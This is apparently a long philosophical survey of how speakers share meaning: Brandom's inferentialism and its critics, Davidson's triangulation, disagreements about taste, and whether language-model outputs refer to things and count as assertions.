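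Perhaps people can communicate if their words have similar inferential roles. Brandom suggests that his use of "electron" resembles that of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, even though their beliefs about electrons differ. Fodor and Lepore (2007) reply in *Brandom Beleaguered* that we can't identify the inferences the two men share without assuming that they share other meanings. Both might infer "It's a subatomic particle" from "It's an electron", but this is the same inference only if they mean the same thing by "subatomic" and "particle", and their beliefs about particles differ too.

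Brandom therefore looks for similarities he can describe without mentioning meaning. He and Rutherford both apply the word "electron" when they see lightning, and both avoid touching a piece of bare metal after saying that a strong current of electrons is flowing through it. Fodor and Lepore answer that this description already relies on meaning and intention. Making the noise "electron" during a storm isn't enough to apply the word to the lightning, and someone can fail to touch the metal without avoiding it.

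### The seventh god and the sun

In *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, Brandom distinguishes what people say from what they are talking about. He accepts that a claim has a different inferential significance for each person who keeps score on it, but thinks people can communicate by translating between their perspectives. This is his main answer, and it doesn't depend on similarity.

One of his examples is a Zoroastrian who says, "The seventh god has risen." Suppose that a traveller hears this in a room with closed shutters. She doesn't believe in a seventh god, but she knows that he uses the phrase for the sun. She can report his claim in two ways:

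- He claims that the seventh god has risen.
- He claims, of the sun, that it has risen.

The report that mentions the god is *de dicto*, meaning it states the speaker's claim in terms he would accept. The report that mentions the sun is *de re*, because it uses the traveller's own words to pick out what the speaker is talking about. The speaker might not recognize his claim in that form.

The *de re* report lets the traveller use what he told her. She believes it is daytime once the sun has risen, so she can put out the lamp. It also lets her check his claim by opening the shutters. If it is still dark, she will say he was wrong, and her reason will be a fact about the sun. The two of them draw different conclusions from "The seventh god has risen", but looking at the same sky can reveal that either of them is mistaken.

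Each scorekeeper uses her own beliefs to decide what another speaker is really committed to. The traveller might be wrong about what the phrase refers to, and somebody else could correct her. Brandom says all perspectives share the *distinction* between what is correct and what someone merely takes to be correct, but they need not agree about which claims are correct. *Brandom on Communication* interprets this as a "global indexical relativism", which seems to make every sentence depend on a perspective, roughly as a sentence with "I" depends on its speaker.

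Whiting argues that translation can't explain understanding, because the traveller must already understand the Zoroastrian to know that "the sun" is the right replacement for "the seventh god". Pronouns may help. When Beryl says "Jones lied in court", a listener who has never heard of Jones can say "He sounds untrustworthy" and still be talking about the same man. Similarly, the traveller could ask "Has it?" without knowing what the seventh god is. Whiting accepts that pronouns can link two speakers' remarks, but points out that the listener can't learn from this link what the other speaker would infer.

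He also notes that the *de re* report keeps some of the speaker's own words. The traveller replaced "the seventh god" but kept "has risen". She may think that the sun rises because the Earth turns, while the Zoroastrian thinks that a god is climbing the sky. If all their inferences contribute to meaning, they don't mean the same by "risen" either. Brandom compares people in conversation to ballroom dancers, who make different movements that together form one dance. Whiting replies that Brandom's speakers only dance next to each other, because each interprets every remark by her own beliefs and nothing makes her adjust to her partner's.

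Fodor and Lepore reject the idea of translating between perspectives more bluntly. Brandom describes understanding as a practical ability to "navigate across the gulf" between people with different beliefs. Fodor and Lepore reply that understanding is simply one person's ability to say what she has in mind and another's ability to understand it, which they call a truism. But this leaves open how much the two people must have in common. The traveller has also understood something important, since she knows what would make the Zoroastrian's claim false.

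Fodor and Lepore's complaint about reference is more serious. Brandom wants to explain what people are talking about from the inferences they make and the commitments they attribute to one another, so he can't take for granted that Rutherford's word and his own both refer to electrons, or that the traveller and the Zoroastrian both refer to the sun. Fodor and Lepore think that words have their contents independently of such inferences, so two speakers can share a content even if their beliefs differ. But they would still need to explain what connects the word "sun" with the sun.

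If their words refer to the same thing, two people can contradict each other without sharing everything Frege meant by a thought. Frege observed that someone who doesn't know that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus can believe something about one and doubt it about the other. Suppose one person says that the morning star is larger than the Earth, and another says that the evening star is smaller than the Earth. Their claims have different contents, but they can't both be true. The first person is wrong, since Venus is slightly smaller than the Earth.

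Neither stargazer has reason to object to the other until someone tells them that they are talking about the same planet. Price's norm of truth gives people a reason to argue only if they realize that their claims conflict. They can learn this from a *de re* report. One stargazer can say of the other, "She claims, of the planet I call the morning star, that it is smaller than the Earth", and then ask her how she knows.

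### Does the idea of error need a second speaker?

Davidson thought a second person was necessary even for a word to be about the sun or a duck. His triangulation argument develops the story about two creatures who react alike until one of them gets something wrong. He meant it to explain both how a thought comes to be about a particular thing and how a thinker gets the idea of being mistaken.

Suppose a lone creature makes a certain noise whenever a duck appears. Light from the duck reaches the creature's eyes and triggers the noise, so the noise is correlated equally with the duck and with the pattern of light on the creature's eyes. Davidson thought that nothing about the creature on its own could make the noise a response to the duck rather than to that pattern. He thought the question of which one it responds to would have no right answer, not just that an observer would find it hard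 to tell.

If a second creature also responds to the duck, notices the first one's responses and connects them with its own, the two creatures and the duck form a triangle. Different light reaches each creature's eyes, but both chains of causes begin at the duck. Davidson took this shared cause to be what their responses are about.

Two speakers can also respond differently to the same object. One reports a duck where the other sees only a decoy, and this difference makes possible the idea that someone can be wrong about how things are. Davidson held that nobody can have thoughts without grasping that idea. If grasping it requires communication with another speaker, then on his view a creature that had never communicated with anyone would have no thoughts.

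Davidson didn't require the two speakers to share a language, since he saw no reason why people must ever speak alike to understand each other. His claim also differs from Burge's. Burge says that the community helps to fix the content of some thoughts, but he accepts only that people need others to *learn* a language, which he treats as a fact of psychology. Psychologists observe children attending to things together with adults from around nine to twelve months. Briscoe agrees that children learn words this way, but he denies that this makes communication part of what it is to have a thought.

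Briscoe objects that communication already requires thoughts. Two people talking about a duck must each be aware that the other is attending to it and have some idea of what the other means, so their first thoughts can't come from conversation.

Briscoe also asks how the second person could help. Davidson held that sensations cause beliefs but can't justify them, so a speaker can't compare her own beliefs with reality. He left it to her interpreter to connect her beliefs with their causes. But Briscoe's best point seems to be that the interpreter has the same limitation. If the interpreter can't check her own beliefs about the duck, she can't check her beliefs about the speaker either. Nor does a difference between two noises show that anyone has made a mistake, unless the noises are already about ducks.

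Brandom offers a different argument for a similar conclusion. He explains the possibility of error through the difference between attributing a claim to someone else and accepting it oneself. A person grasps that a claim can be wrong when she takes another speaker to be committed to it but refuses to accept it herself.

Briscoe replies that people draw the same distinction when they reason alone. A woman might believe that a mysterious stranger stole some candlesticks, then learn that the stranger was Detective Shade in disguise and that he took nothing. She can then say that she once believed, of Detective Shade, that he stole the candlesticks. She attributes the belief to her earlier self without accepting it.

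The distinction can also matter within a single train of thought. Briscoe imagines working in a library and thinking that his dog, Behemoth, can wait for his walk. He then remembers the dog's recent accidents on the carpet, rejects the thought as wishful and hurries home. On his view, any rational person sees that "Do I believe that the dog can wait?" and "Can the dog wait?" are different questions, even though they would answer both by thinking about the dog.

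The people in these examples already speak a language, so the examples don't prove that somebody who had never spoken to anyone could reason this way. Briscoe seems right that Brandom has given no reason to think that correcting oneself depends on correcting others. But Briscoe assumes in his examples that a lone thinker's thoughts are already about dogs and carpets, which is what Davidson wanted to explain.

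Briscoe uses natural selection to explain what a response is about. A small bird's alarm response might be about hawks rather than patterns of light, because fleeing helped the bird's ancestors only when there was a hawk. This account doesn't require a second speaker, but it would have to explain much more to cover thoughts about detectives.

### Whose taste decides?

In all these cases, who is right depends on facts about the bridge, Venus or the duck. With claims about taste, two people may be able to talk about the same thing, and even make the same claim about it, without a single standard for whether the claim is true. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity*, discusses Tim, who loves stewed rhubarb and says that it's delicious, and Paul, who dislikes it and says that it isn't. The table shows three accounts of what they are doing.

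| Account | Do Tim and Paul affirm and deny the same thing? | Whose taste decides whether Tim's claim is true? | If Tim later comes to dislike rhubarb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contextualism | No, each talks about his own taste | Tim's when he spoke | His earlier claim is still true |
| Nonindexical contextualism | Yes | Tim's when he spoke | His earlier claim is still true |
| MacFarlane's relativism | Yes | That of whoever is assessing it | He must count it as false and take it back |

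On ordinary contextualism, "Rhubarb is delicious" works like "I like rhubarb", so Paul doesn't contradict Tim when he denies it. On nonindexical contextualism and MacFarlane's relativism, the two speakers share a content whose truth varies with taste. Under nonindexical contextualism, if Paul dislikes rhubarb but flatters Tim by agreeing that it is delicious, Paul says something false even though Tim says the same thing truly. Under relativism, Tim can correctly call his own claim true while Paul correctly calls it false, because no one's taste is authoritative.

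Kneer's fish-stick study counts against MacFarlane's account because the participants didn't think John had to take anything back. Their answers fit either form of contextualism.

Wright objects that even if people did take back such claims, this wouldn't show that truth varies with the assessor. Someone who thought there was an objective fact about whether rhubarb is delicious would also take back a verdict he now considered mistaken. People also withdraw claims when they get new evidence. A hill walker who says of a peak in the mist "That could be the summit" may say, after studying the map, that it couldn't have been. MacFarlane can use retraction to argue against contextualism, but he needs another reason to reject the view that taste has a single standard.

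Wright prefers to describe when people call food delicious and what makes them withdraw the claim, without introducing a special kind of truth. This helps with Anna's coffee, where grammar alone couldn't settle whether "This coffee is good" is judged by an impersonal standard. Anna may say "This coffee is good" in the same circumstances as "I like this coffee." But Ben can object to the first claim by pointing out that she has just brushed her teeth, or that nobody else can stand the coffee. Wright thinks such objections matter because people want to know about stable tastes that others can share.

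Anna might withdraw "This coffee is good" in response, while still insisting that she likes it. So her claim about the coffee depends on more than whether she likes it at that moment. If she and Ben have both tasted it properly, and plenty of people agree with each of them, there may be nothing else to show that either is wrong.

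## Do a language model's sentences have the content they would have from a person?

If a driver says that a bridge is closed and a road crew says that it is open, they can contradict each other because they are talking about the same bridge. If a chatbot outputs "The bridge is open", it contradicts the driver only if its words are also about that bridge. Readers will take them that way, but philosophers disagree about whether the sentence already has that meaning or the readers supply it.

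Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate the difference with an example. At a picnic, ants crawling through the sand happen to leave a trail that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same time Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. His message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false because Kurt Gödel proved that result. The ants' trail isn't about anyone, even though anyone who knows English can read it.

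Following Kripke, philosophers also distinguish what a name refers to, its *semantic reference*, from what its user has in mind, the *speaker's reference*. If a driver in fog mistakes the railway bridge for Mill Bridge and says "Mill Bridge is closed", he is thinking of the railway bridge, but the name refers to Mill Bridge. A chatbot's words might have semantic reference even if the system has nothing in mind.

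### The octopus and the coconut

The current debate began in 2020, when the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They defined form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on paper or bytes (Rhee 2026, *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*). They took meaning to be a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Pretraining supplies only form, so on their view more text would not help.

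Bender and Koller imagined a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It could learn to imitate their use of the word "coconut" perfectly. But as Koch explains in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Bender and Koller hold that the octopus still wouldn't know what the word means, because it has never been on land and can't connect the word with coconuts.

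This argument is about what a system can *learn*. Mandelkern and Linzen ask a different question, whether a model's words *refer*. People who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms with the word "elm", so the octopus might use a word that refers to coconuts while knowing nothing about them.

### What Luke knows about Peano

Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which says that he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and Luke repeats this claim in a message. His one substantial belief about Peano is false of Peano but true of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But his message is false, so the name must get its reference in some other way.

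Mandelkern and Linzen follow Kripke's account of names in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Some people gave Peano a name, others picked it up from them, and a chain of uses led from Peano to the sentence that Luke read. Luke can refer to Peano without knowing about this chain. He can even be wrong in thinking that Peano's contemporaries used the name "Peano", since people might have given it to him only later.

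Now suppose engineers train a model on the same sentence, and it outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". The model has never met Peano and can't tell him from Gödel, but Luke can't tell them apart either. The sceptic says that form doesn't determine reference and that form is all a model gets. Mandelkern and Linzen accept the first claim but point out that the strings in the training text also have a history of use, which can connect them to Peano whether or not the model has access to that history.

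Their main question is whether a model belongs to the linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They don't claim to prove that it does, but they find the standard objections weak. For example, membership might require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but models should be good at this because connections between words are what they learn from text. A model learns from the text of many communities, which may make the reference of some of its words indeterminate, but this is also true of people to a lesser degree.

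Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen that shows text and sends his replies for contact with the world. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the familiar false claim about Peano. Most people would probably say that he refers to Peano, so isolation from the world doesn't seem to prevent reference. But Izzy is a human being who has a mind and wants to get out, and many sceptics doubt that a language model has a mind.

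### Can design replace an intention?

Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any intention required must be modest. It can't be to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, because Luke would then refer to Gödel. It also can't require explicit thoughts about a linguistic community, because children use names without such thoughts. They leave open whether a model could have an implicit intention to follow the community's use.

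Koch argues that the names in a model's text can refer even if the model has no intentions. He assumes that models have no mental states, and he treats learning a name separately from using it later. People usually use names automatically, and he thinks a name keeps its reference as long as the user doesn't form an intention to use it differently. A system without intentions trivially meets that condition. Learning a name requires something to connect the learner's later uses with other people's earlier ones. An intention can do this in people, but Koch thinks a model's design does it, because engineers build models to use words just as the training texts use them. He concludes that the names in a model's text refer to the same things as ours, and extends this to many general terms.

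Koch says that the design rules out cases like the aardvark, which seems too strong. A user can tell a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon, and the chatbot may then output "Napoleon probably needs more ants." It would be odd to read this as being about the emperor. The design preserves whichever use of a name the surrounding text has established, which here is the user's new one. But the example doesn't harm Koch's view much, because he also allows a chatbot to pick up a name's reference from a user for the length of a chat.

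Others argue for a similar conclusion in a different way. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication but holds that its outputs can still have meaning and be true or false. Its subtitle mentions "design intention", which suggests that the engineers' intentions could replace the model's. Stone and Stojnić point out that no designer settled what a chatbot's sentences should express. This is an obstacle to the proposal unless it is enough for designers to have a general intention that the system use English words as people do. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial and prefers an approach inspired by J. L. Austin. Koch (2025) defends the Kripkean strategy in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*

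### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that meaning requires certain intentions and that language models lack them. They support the first premise with a story about an ambiguous word. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If that judgment is right, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. Sita's intention also matters when she says "Malik is quite tall" about a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall. What she says is true if she means tall for his age and false if she means tall for a human being.

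They then generalize this to all words. Sounds and marks have meaning only by convention, and the conventions could have been different. In British English "boot" can refer to a car's storage space, while in Canada it refers to footwear, so Sita's intention settles which variety of English she is speaking. She can't mean whatever she likes, because in Toronto she has no reason to expect listeners to think of a car. But they argue that without an intention that ties a string to one set of conventions, the string could belong to any of infinitely many possible languages.

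This generalization seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The user's question has established the language and the topic. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for something like this when they discuss "tall", by setting aside outputs that are "piggy-backing" on a user's prompt. If a prompt can establish that "tall" means tall for a five-year-old, it can presumably also establish that "bat" is an English word for an animal.

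Stone and Stojnić's example of the doctor with the stopped watch also counts against the premise, since the nurse rightly followed what his words meant, not what he had in mind. Perhaps a speaker's intention selects which of two words spelled "bat" she is using, and convention determines the rest of the meaning. An intention would then be necessary only where the words and the conversation leave more than one reading open.

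The premise about models doesn't assume that intentions are conscious plans. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and she implicitly intends the animal if a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak. They give several reasons why models lack even this:

- Tokens often don't match units of meaning, so a model may process "Jackson" in pieces.
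- The word "bat" has the same vector (the list of numbers that encodes it) whether the text is about animals or sport.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers marks them as language.
- Training teaches the model only to predict tokens.
- The choice of each token is partly random. Sita chooses among different ways of expressing one belief, whereas a model may choose among tokens that lead to incompatible answers.

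The claim about "bat" is true only of the model's input stage. Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that the network then adjusts its representation of each word to the words around it, so "play" is represented differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". The same should apply to "bat" in a text about mammals and in one about cricket. It also doesn't matter much that nothing labels the numbers as language, since signals in a person's nerves aren't labelled either. The randomness is a bigger problem for the claim that the *model* means something, because incompatible continuations don't seem to express a single belief. But it matters less to what a sentence means once the model has output it.

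### How much of the intention is left?

On this account of implicit intentions, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version of the Peano story, Lucy reads the false claim on a webpage. She defers to the page's author without having to think about it, because reading the page gave her a concept of Peano that now explains how she uses the name. If she later calls her aardvark Peano, she acquires a second concept.

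A mechanism could fill this role without a conscious intention. The system would need one internal state that came from text about the mathematician and led it to use the name for him, and another that led it to use the name for the aardvark. Koch's appeal to design doesn't establish that models have such states, but training could in principle produce them, and representations that change with context are a step towards them.

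Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that these states carry information about tokens, not about Peano. They make this point against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who compare a model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning although the copier intends nothing. Unlike a copier, a model produces new text, but Lederman and Mahowald say that its outputs can still derive their meaning from the training text because the model is causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

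Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose texts follow the same patterns as English but mean very different things. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same internal numbers and produce the same outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that training is not sensitive to meaning.

This may be a good reply to Lederman and Mahowald, but it doesn't refute the inheritance view, because Luke would fail the same test. If he had read the same sentence in a community where "Peano" named a baker, nothing in his head would be different, but he would be talking about the baker. Externalists hold that a word's history can fix its reference even if the speaker can't detect that history.

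They have a stronger objection to Cappelen and Dever's proposal that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system received under that name in training. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of what the training text says under that name comes from a famous boxer, then a model that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a reason to count the current conversation as part of the name's history, as Koch does. The chatbot's use of the name then traces back to the customer who gave it.

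The content of some outputs would remain unsettled even then. If a user asks for any sentence at all and the model outputs "A bat is stuck in the window", there may be no answer to which kind of bat the sentence is about, whereas Sita could have told us which kind she meant.

### Meaning without starting from reference

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a different approach, taken by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill. On a *conceptual-role* theory, a word's meaning comes from the role its associated concept plays in reasoning. A model learns how tokens relate to one another, and Piantadosi and Hill suggest that this can give at least some of its words a meaning without any contact with the things those words stand for. The idea works best for logical words. For example, someone means "and" by a word if she is disposed to infer "*A* and *B*" from *A* together with *B*, and to infer both *A*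 and *B* from "*A* and *B*".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that a model may follow this pattern, but object that an electrical circuit called an AND-gate follows it too. The gate gives a high voltage only if both inputs are high, and nobody thinks the gate means "and". The pattern amounts to conjunction only if *A* and *B* are already claims. Since they have argued that a model's outputs express no claims, they conclude that the model's "and" has no meaning.

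This objection relies on their main argument, so it can't persuade someone who rejects that argument. It also treats "and" in isolation, whereas a conceptual-role theorist can say that all of a model's words acquire their roles together. But theories that base meaning on inference have trouble explaining shared meaning, since no model makes exactly the inferences that a given person makes. Mandelkern and Linzen add that roles can't determine reference. In Putnam's thought experiment, people on another planet reason about "water" just as we do, but their word refers to a different liquid. So a shared role might give a model's "and" the same meaning as ours, but it wouldn't be enough to determine what "water" or the name of a bridge refers to.

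Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's theory to models. Brandom explains content by the norms of language use and doesn't start from what speakers have in mind, so they can stay neutral about whether models have intentions. They reject truth-conditional theories of meaning, at least for models. On their view, truth for a model is relative to its training data, so such theories would make its outputs meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. This argument won't convince Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who accept that the outputs are meaningless.

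For models, Arai and Tsugawa propose a *consensus* theory of truth, based on interaction with people and on mechanisms such as training on human preferences. They give the formula that developers use to train the reward model:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the answer people preferred, $y_l$ is the answer they liked less, and $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the average penalty, $L$, by raising the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

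If the raters prefer "The bridge is closed", this training rewards a high score for it even when lorries are crossing the bridge. So if truth for a model means support from its data or its raters, the chatbot's sentence could be true while the driver's identical sentence was false, and the two would differ in content. Arai and Tsugawa avoid the problem of intentions, but they give up the impersonal standard that the driver's claim has to meet and that Brandom wanted to keep.

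### One name, many profiles

The physicist Joo Yull Rhee accepts the inheritance argument but thinks it treats reference too much like a direct link between a word and a thing. He proposes that a name has a *referential profile*. This includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, feelings, inferences, social uses and ways of correcting mistakes, which together let speakers converge on the same thing. We judge that someone is talking about Paris by whether she can answer questions about it, accept corrections and return to the subject later, because we can't inspect her mental images of the city.

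A model has no memories or perceptions to contribute. Rhee argues that it can still acquire part of the profile, because people's dealings with Paris shape what they write, and training turns the patterns in their writing into relations among numbers. This helps explain how a model can treat "Paris" as the French city in one conversation and the Texan one in another, which a chain of uses leaves unexplained. He calls the resulting reference "derivative" because it depends on people who have seen the city, and he doesn't claim that models refer as people do.

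Whether a model's sentence about Paris has the same content as a person's depends on how much of the profile counts as content. If the memories and feelings count, the two sentences differ in content, but a Parisian's sentence would also differ from that of someone who has never been to France, because their profiles are very different. If content depends only on the city the profiles converge on, the model and both people can make the same claim about it.

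### What each answer costs

The inheritance view gives a chatbot's sentence the same content as a person's. If "Mill Bridge" and "open" have the reference they have in the community, then "Mill Bridge is open" is true or false under the same conditions whether a driver or a chatbot produces it. But the view needs more than a history of names, because "is" has to refer to the time of the conversation, not to the day when someone wrote a similar sentence in the training text. So the conventions of English, including those for tense and for words like "here", must also govern the chatbot's output.

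The drawback of this view is that a sentence can have content that nobody ever had in mind. If Koch is right that models have no mental states, a chatbot may output a false sentence about a bridge even though neither the system nor any engineer or author of the training text ever had the thought it expresses. Anyone who believes that content must come from a mind will find this hard to accept.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye avoid this, but they have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful and are so useful. They say that readers give the outputs an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker of English produced them, and can gain knowledge by doing so. On this view, a reader who took "a bat is a mammal" to be about sports equipment would have chosen a less useful interpretation but would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood the sentence. Similarly, if a chatbot gave the wrong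 birthday for someone, its output would be false only under the reader's interpretation.

This seems a more serious problem than the one the inheritance view faces. Readers of a chatbot's answer do argue about what it says, and they use the words and the conversation to settle the matter, just as they would with an anonymous note. On the inheritance view, these can be real disagreements about the answer's content. The view still implies that some outputs have no definite content, because only a speaker's intention could have settled what they say.

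### When the community learns from the model

On the inheritance view, the content of a model's words depends on how the community uses them. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) point out in *Technohybridism* that if content depends on communal practice, as Putnam and Burge argued, then a technology that takes part in the practice can also change the content. This can happen even if the model's outputs have no content of their own, as long as people treat them as meaningful and reuse them.

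Liapis and Panagopoulos call this process *recursive semantic normalization*. A model generates a phrase, people select it and adopt it, and it persists long enough to influence what others say. This can happen even if nobody trains another model on the results. A frequent phrase is not yet a norm, however. They look for three signs that it has become one: people correct departures from it, expect one another to use it, and write it into templates or style guides. For example, teachers might adopt a chatbot's wording for feedback and put it into their criteria for marking students' work.

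The same could happen to the word "closed". Suppose that chatbots regularly call a bridge "closed" when it only has a weight limit, and the county's clerks copy this into their notices. At first the notices are false. But if editors start to change "restricted" to "closed", drivers come to expect this usage and the county's style guide requires it, the word will have a new meaning there. A driver who then calls such a bridge closed will be right. Calling a bridge with no weight limit "closed" in a notice still won't make it closed in the new sense.

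Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that people used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that roughly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases was model-assisted by late that year. A preprint reports that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech. People also resist some of these words. For example, "delve" became less frequent in research abstracts after it gained a reputation as a sign of ChatGPT. These findings concern how often people use certain words, which Liapis and Panagopoulos acknowledge is not a change in meaning. They know of no evidence yet that model text has changed the distinctions people draw or the inferences they accept. To find such evidence, researchers would also have to estimate how usage would have changed without the models, because word meanings change anyway.

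## Does a language model assert, or does someone assert through it?

A pupil who reads "The bridge is closed" aloud from a worksheet utters a sentence with its ordinary content but claims nothing. A chatbot's output could be like that, or it could be a claim made by the chatbot itself or by a company through the chatbot. The difference matters to a user who takes a longer route after reading the same sentence from a chatbot and then learns that the bridge was open. He may want to know who misinformed him and who owes him an apology.

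Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller give a quick argument that machines can assert. Almotahari (2025) quotes it in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* in order to resist it. If an announcement over an airport loudspeaker is an assertion when an employee makes it, Freiman and Miller ask, why isn't it one when a computer produces the same words? Travellers learn the same thing either way, but people also learn the time from a clock, which doesn't assert anything. A theory of machine assertion therefore has to specify what an asserter needs besides being a useful source of information.

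### Being open to sanction

Butlin and Viebahn hold that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and that the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. A thermometer's readings have a descriptive function because people make and keep thermometers for readings that match the temperature. A base model's outputs have no such function, because pretraining only makes them statistically probable. They allow that further training may supply this function if it rewards correctness or "groundedness", which is roughly how well a source supports an output. Training that rewards only what raters enjoy reading presumably would not supply it.

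Their account of sanction, as Williams and Bayne report it, has three conditions:

- People keep track of how credible the asserter is.
- The asserter is sensitive to the fact that they do so.
- Losing credibility is bad for the asserter.

The driver who misread the muddy sign meets all of these conditions. His sister remembers what he gets wrong, he knows that she does, and he would be worse off if she stopped believing him. Butlin and Viebahn rule out base models as asserters based on function alone, but we can also apply the conditions on sanction to these models.

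| Requirement | Base model | Model trained further for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Its outputs have the function of describing | No | Perhaps |
| People keep track of its credibility | They could | Yes |
| It is sensitive to this | No, since nobody's trust or distrust shaped it | Perhaps, since people's ratings shaped it |
| Losing credibility is bad for it | No reason to think so | No reason to think so |

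It is rather generous to say that models are "perhaps" sensitive to sanctions. A sanction has to come from the agents an asserter interacts with, but the people who rate a model during training are mostly not its later users. If a user quietly stops believing a chatbot, nothing in the model changes. Some products come closer to meeting the requirement. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* mentions the companion app Replika, which reminds its users that it is still learning from them and welcomes negative feedback.

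Butlin and Viebahn use an imaginary thermometer to show why sensitivity isn't enough for assertion. It has a button that people press when they think a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its credibility and it responds, yet it seems implausible that it makes assertions or that pressing the button sanctions it. They conclude that an asserter must also have interests that a loss of credibility can damage. They don't define interests, but they suggest that to have them a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

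### Punishment or repair?

By this standard, retraining a chatbot is a repair. Suppose a chatbot keeps saying that open bridges are closed, and engineers train it until it stops. The training makes it more accurate without leaving it worse off, just as recalibration does for the thermometer. Engineers do speak of penalties in training, but these are numbers they use to adjust the network, and calling them penalties doesn't make them unwelcome to anything.

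Withdrawing a chatbot from service doesn't punish the model, even though it doesn't improve it as a repair would. A cook who throws out a faulty thermometer isn't punishing it either. Withdrawal hurts the company, which loses income and reputation, so if angry users sanction anyone by leaving, they sanction the company.

The same treatment can both correct a person and sanction them. A court that sends a speeding driver on a road-safety course hopes to improve his driving, but the course is still a sanction, because he would rather be at home and the court imposes it for something he did. Whether retraining a model is a sanction therefore depends on whether the retraining, or the distrust that led to it, matters to the model, and we can't tell that by looking at the procedure. A chatbot's output that it minds wouldn't settle the question either, because its training text contains many statements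 by people who mind things, and it could be reproducing them.

It isn't obvious that an asserter must have something to lose. A dying woman who names her attacker is surely making an assertion, though it hardly matters to her whether the police trust her next month. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that they require only the *capacity* to be sanctioned, which she has had all her life. There is also a rival explanation of what the thermometer lacks. Williams and Bayne point out that it can't explain or defend its readings, doesn't understand them and uses language only to report a temperature. They think that if an engineer added all of these abilities, we would be less sure that it couldn't make even a partial form of assertion, which they distinguish from assertion proper. If they are right, the thermometer's lack of interests may be only part of the reason it doesn't seem to assert anything.

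The thermometer example is also relevant to whether post-training holds a model to a rule. Other people correct the woman in Kripke's story when she answers 5 to 68 + 57, and post-training likewise pushes a model's answers towards ones people accept. Williams and Bayne give the similar example of a carer who tells a small child "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros", and they note that losing credibility isn't bad for young children in any robust sense. So correction doesn't seem to require that the learner has a reputation to protect.

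The standard that the correction enforces matters more. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank that trains a network to predict which loans borrowers will fail to repay. The bank then changes the feedback from whether each answer was right to how much money it cost. The retrained network may make more mistakes about who will default. Cappelen and Dever point out that we could also say that its "yes" has changed its meaning from "safe from default" to "safe from *costly* default", and that it isn't making more mistakes. This would surprise a customer who reads "yes" in the ordinary way. A carer who says "rhinoceros" can turn out to be wrong about the picture, but if the feedback determines what "yes" means, the bank can never learn from the feedback that it has been rewarding false answers.

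### What a chatbot has in common with a toddler

Williams and Bayne think we should take chatbot assertion seriously for three reasons. First, some outputs have a descriptive function. Second, chatbots seem to operate in different modes, such as asking questions, giving warnings, quoting people and writing stories. A false sentence troubles us when it is presented as fact but not when it appears in a story we asked for, and complaining that a chatbot "hallucinates" assumes that it presents some things as facts. Third, chatbots behave in some ways like asserters. People expect an asserter to defend a claim against reasonable challenges, explain the grounds for it, not contradict it a moment later and retract it if it proves unsupported. Williams and Bayne judged in 2024 that advanced chatbots did all of this to an impressive degree, though far from perfectly.

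Against this they set four objections, and they think each of them shows that chatbots have some necessary feature only in part.

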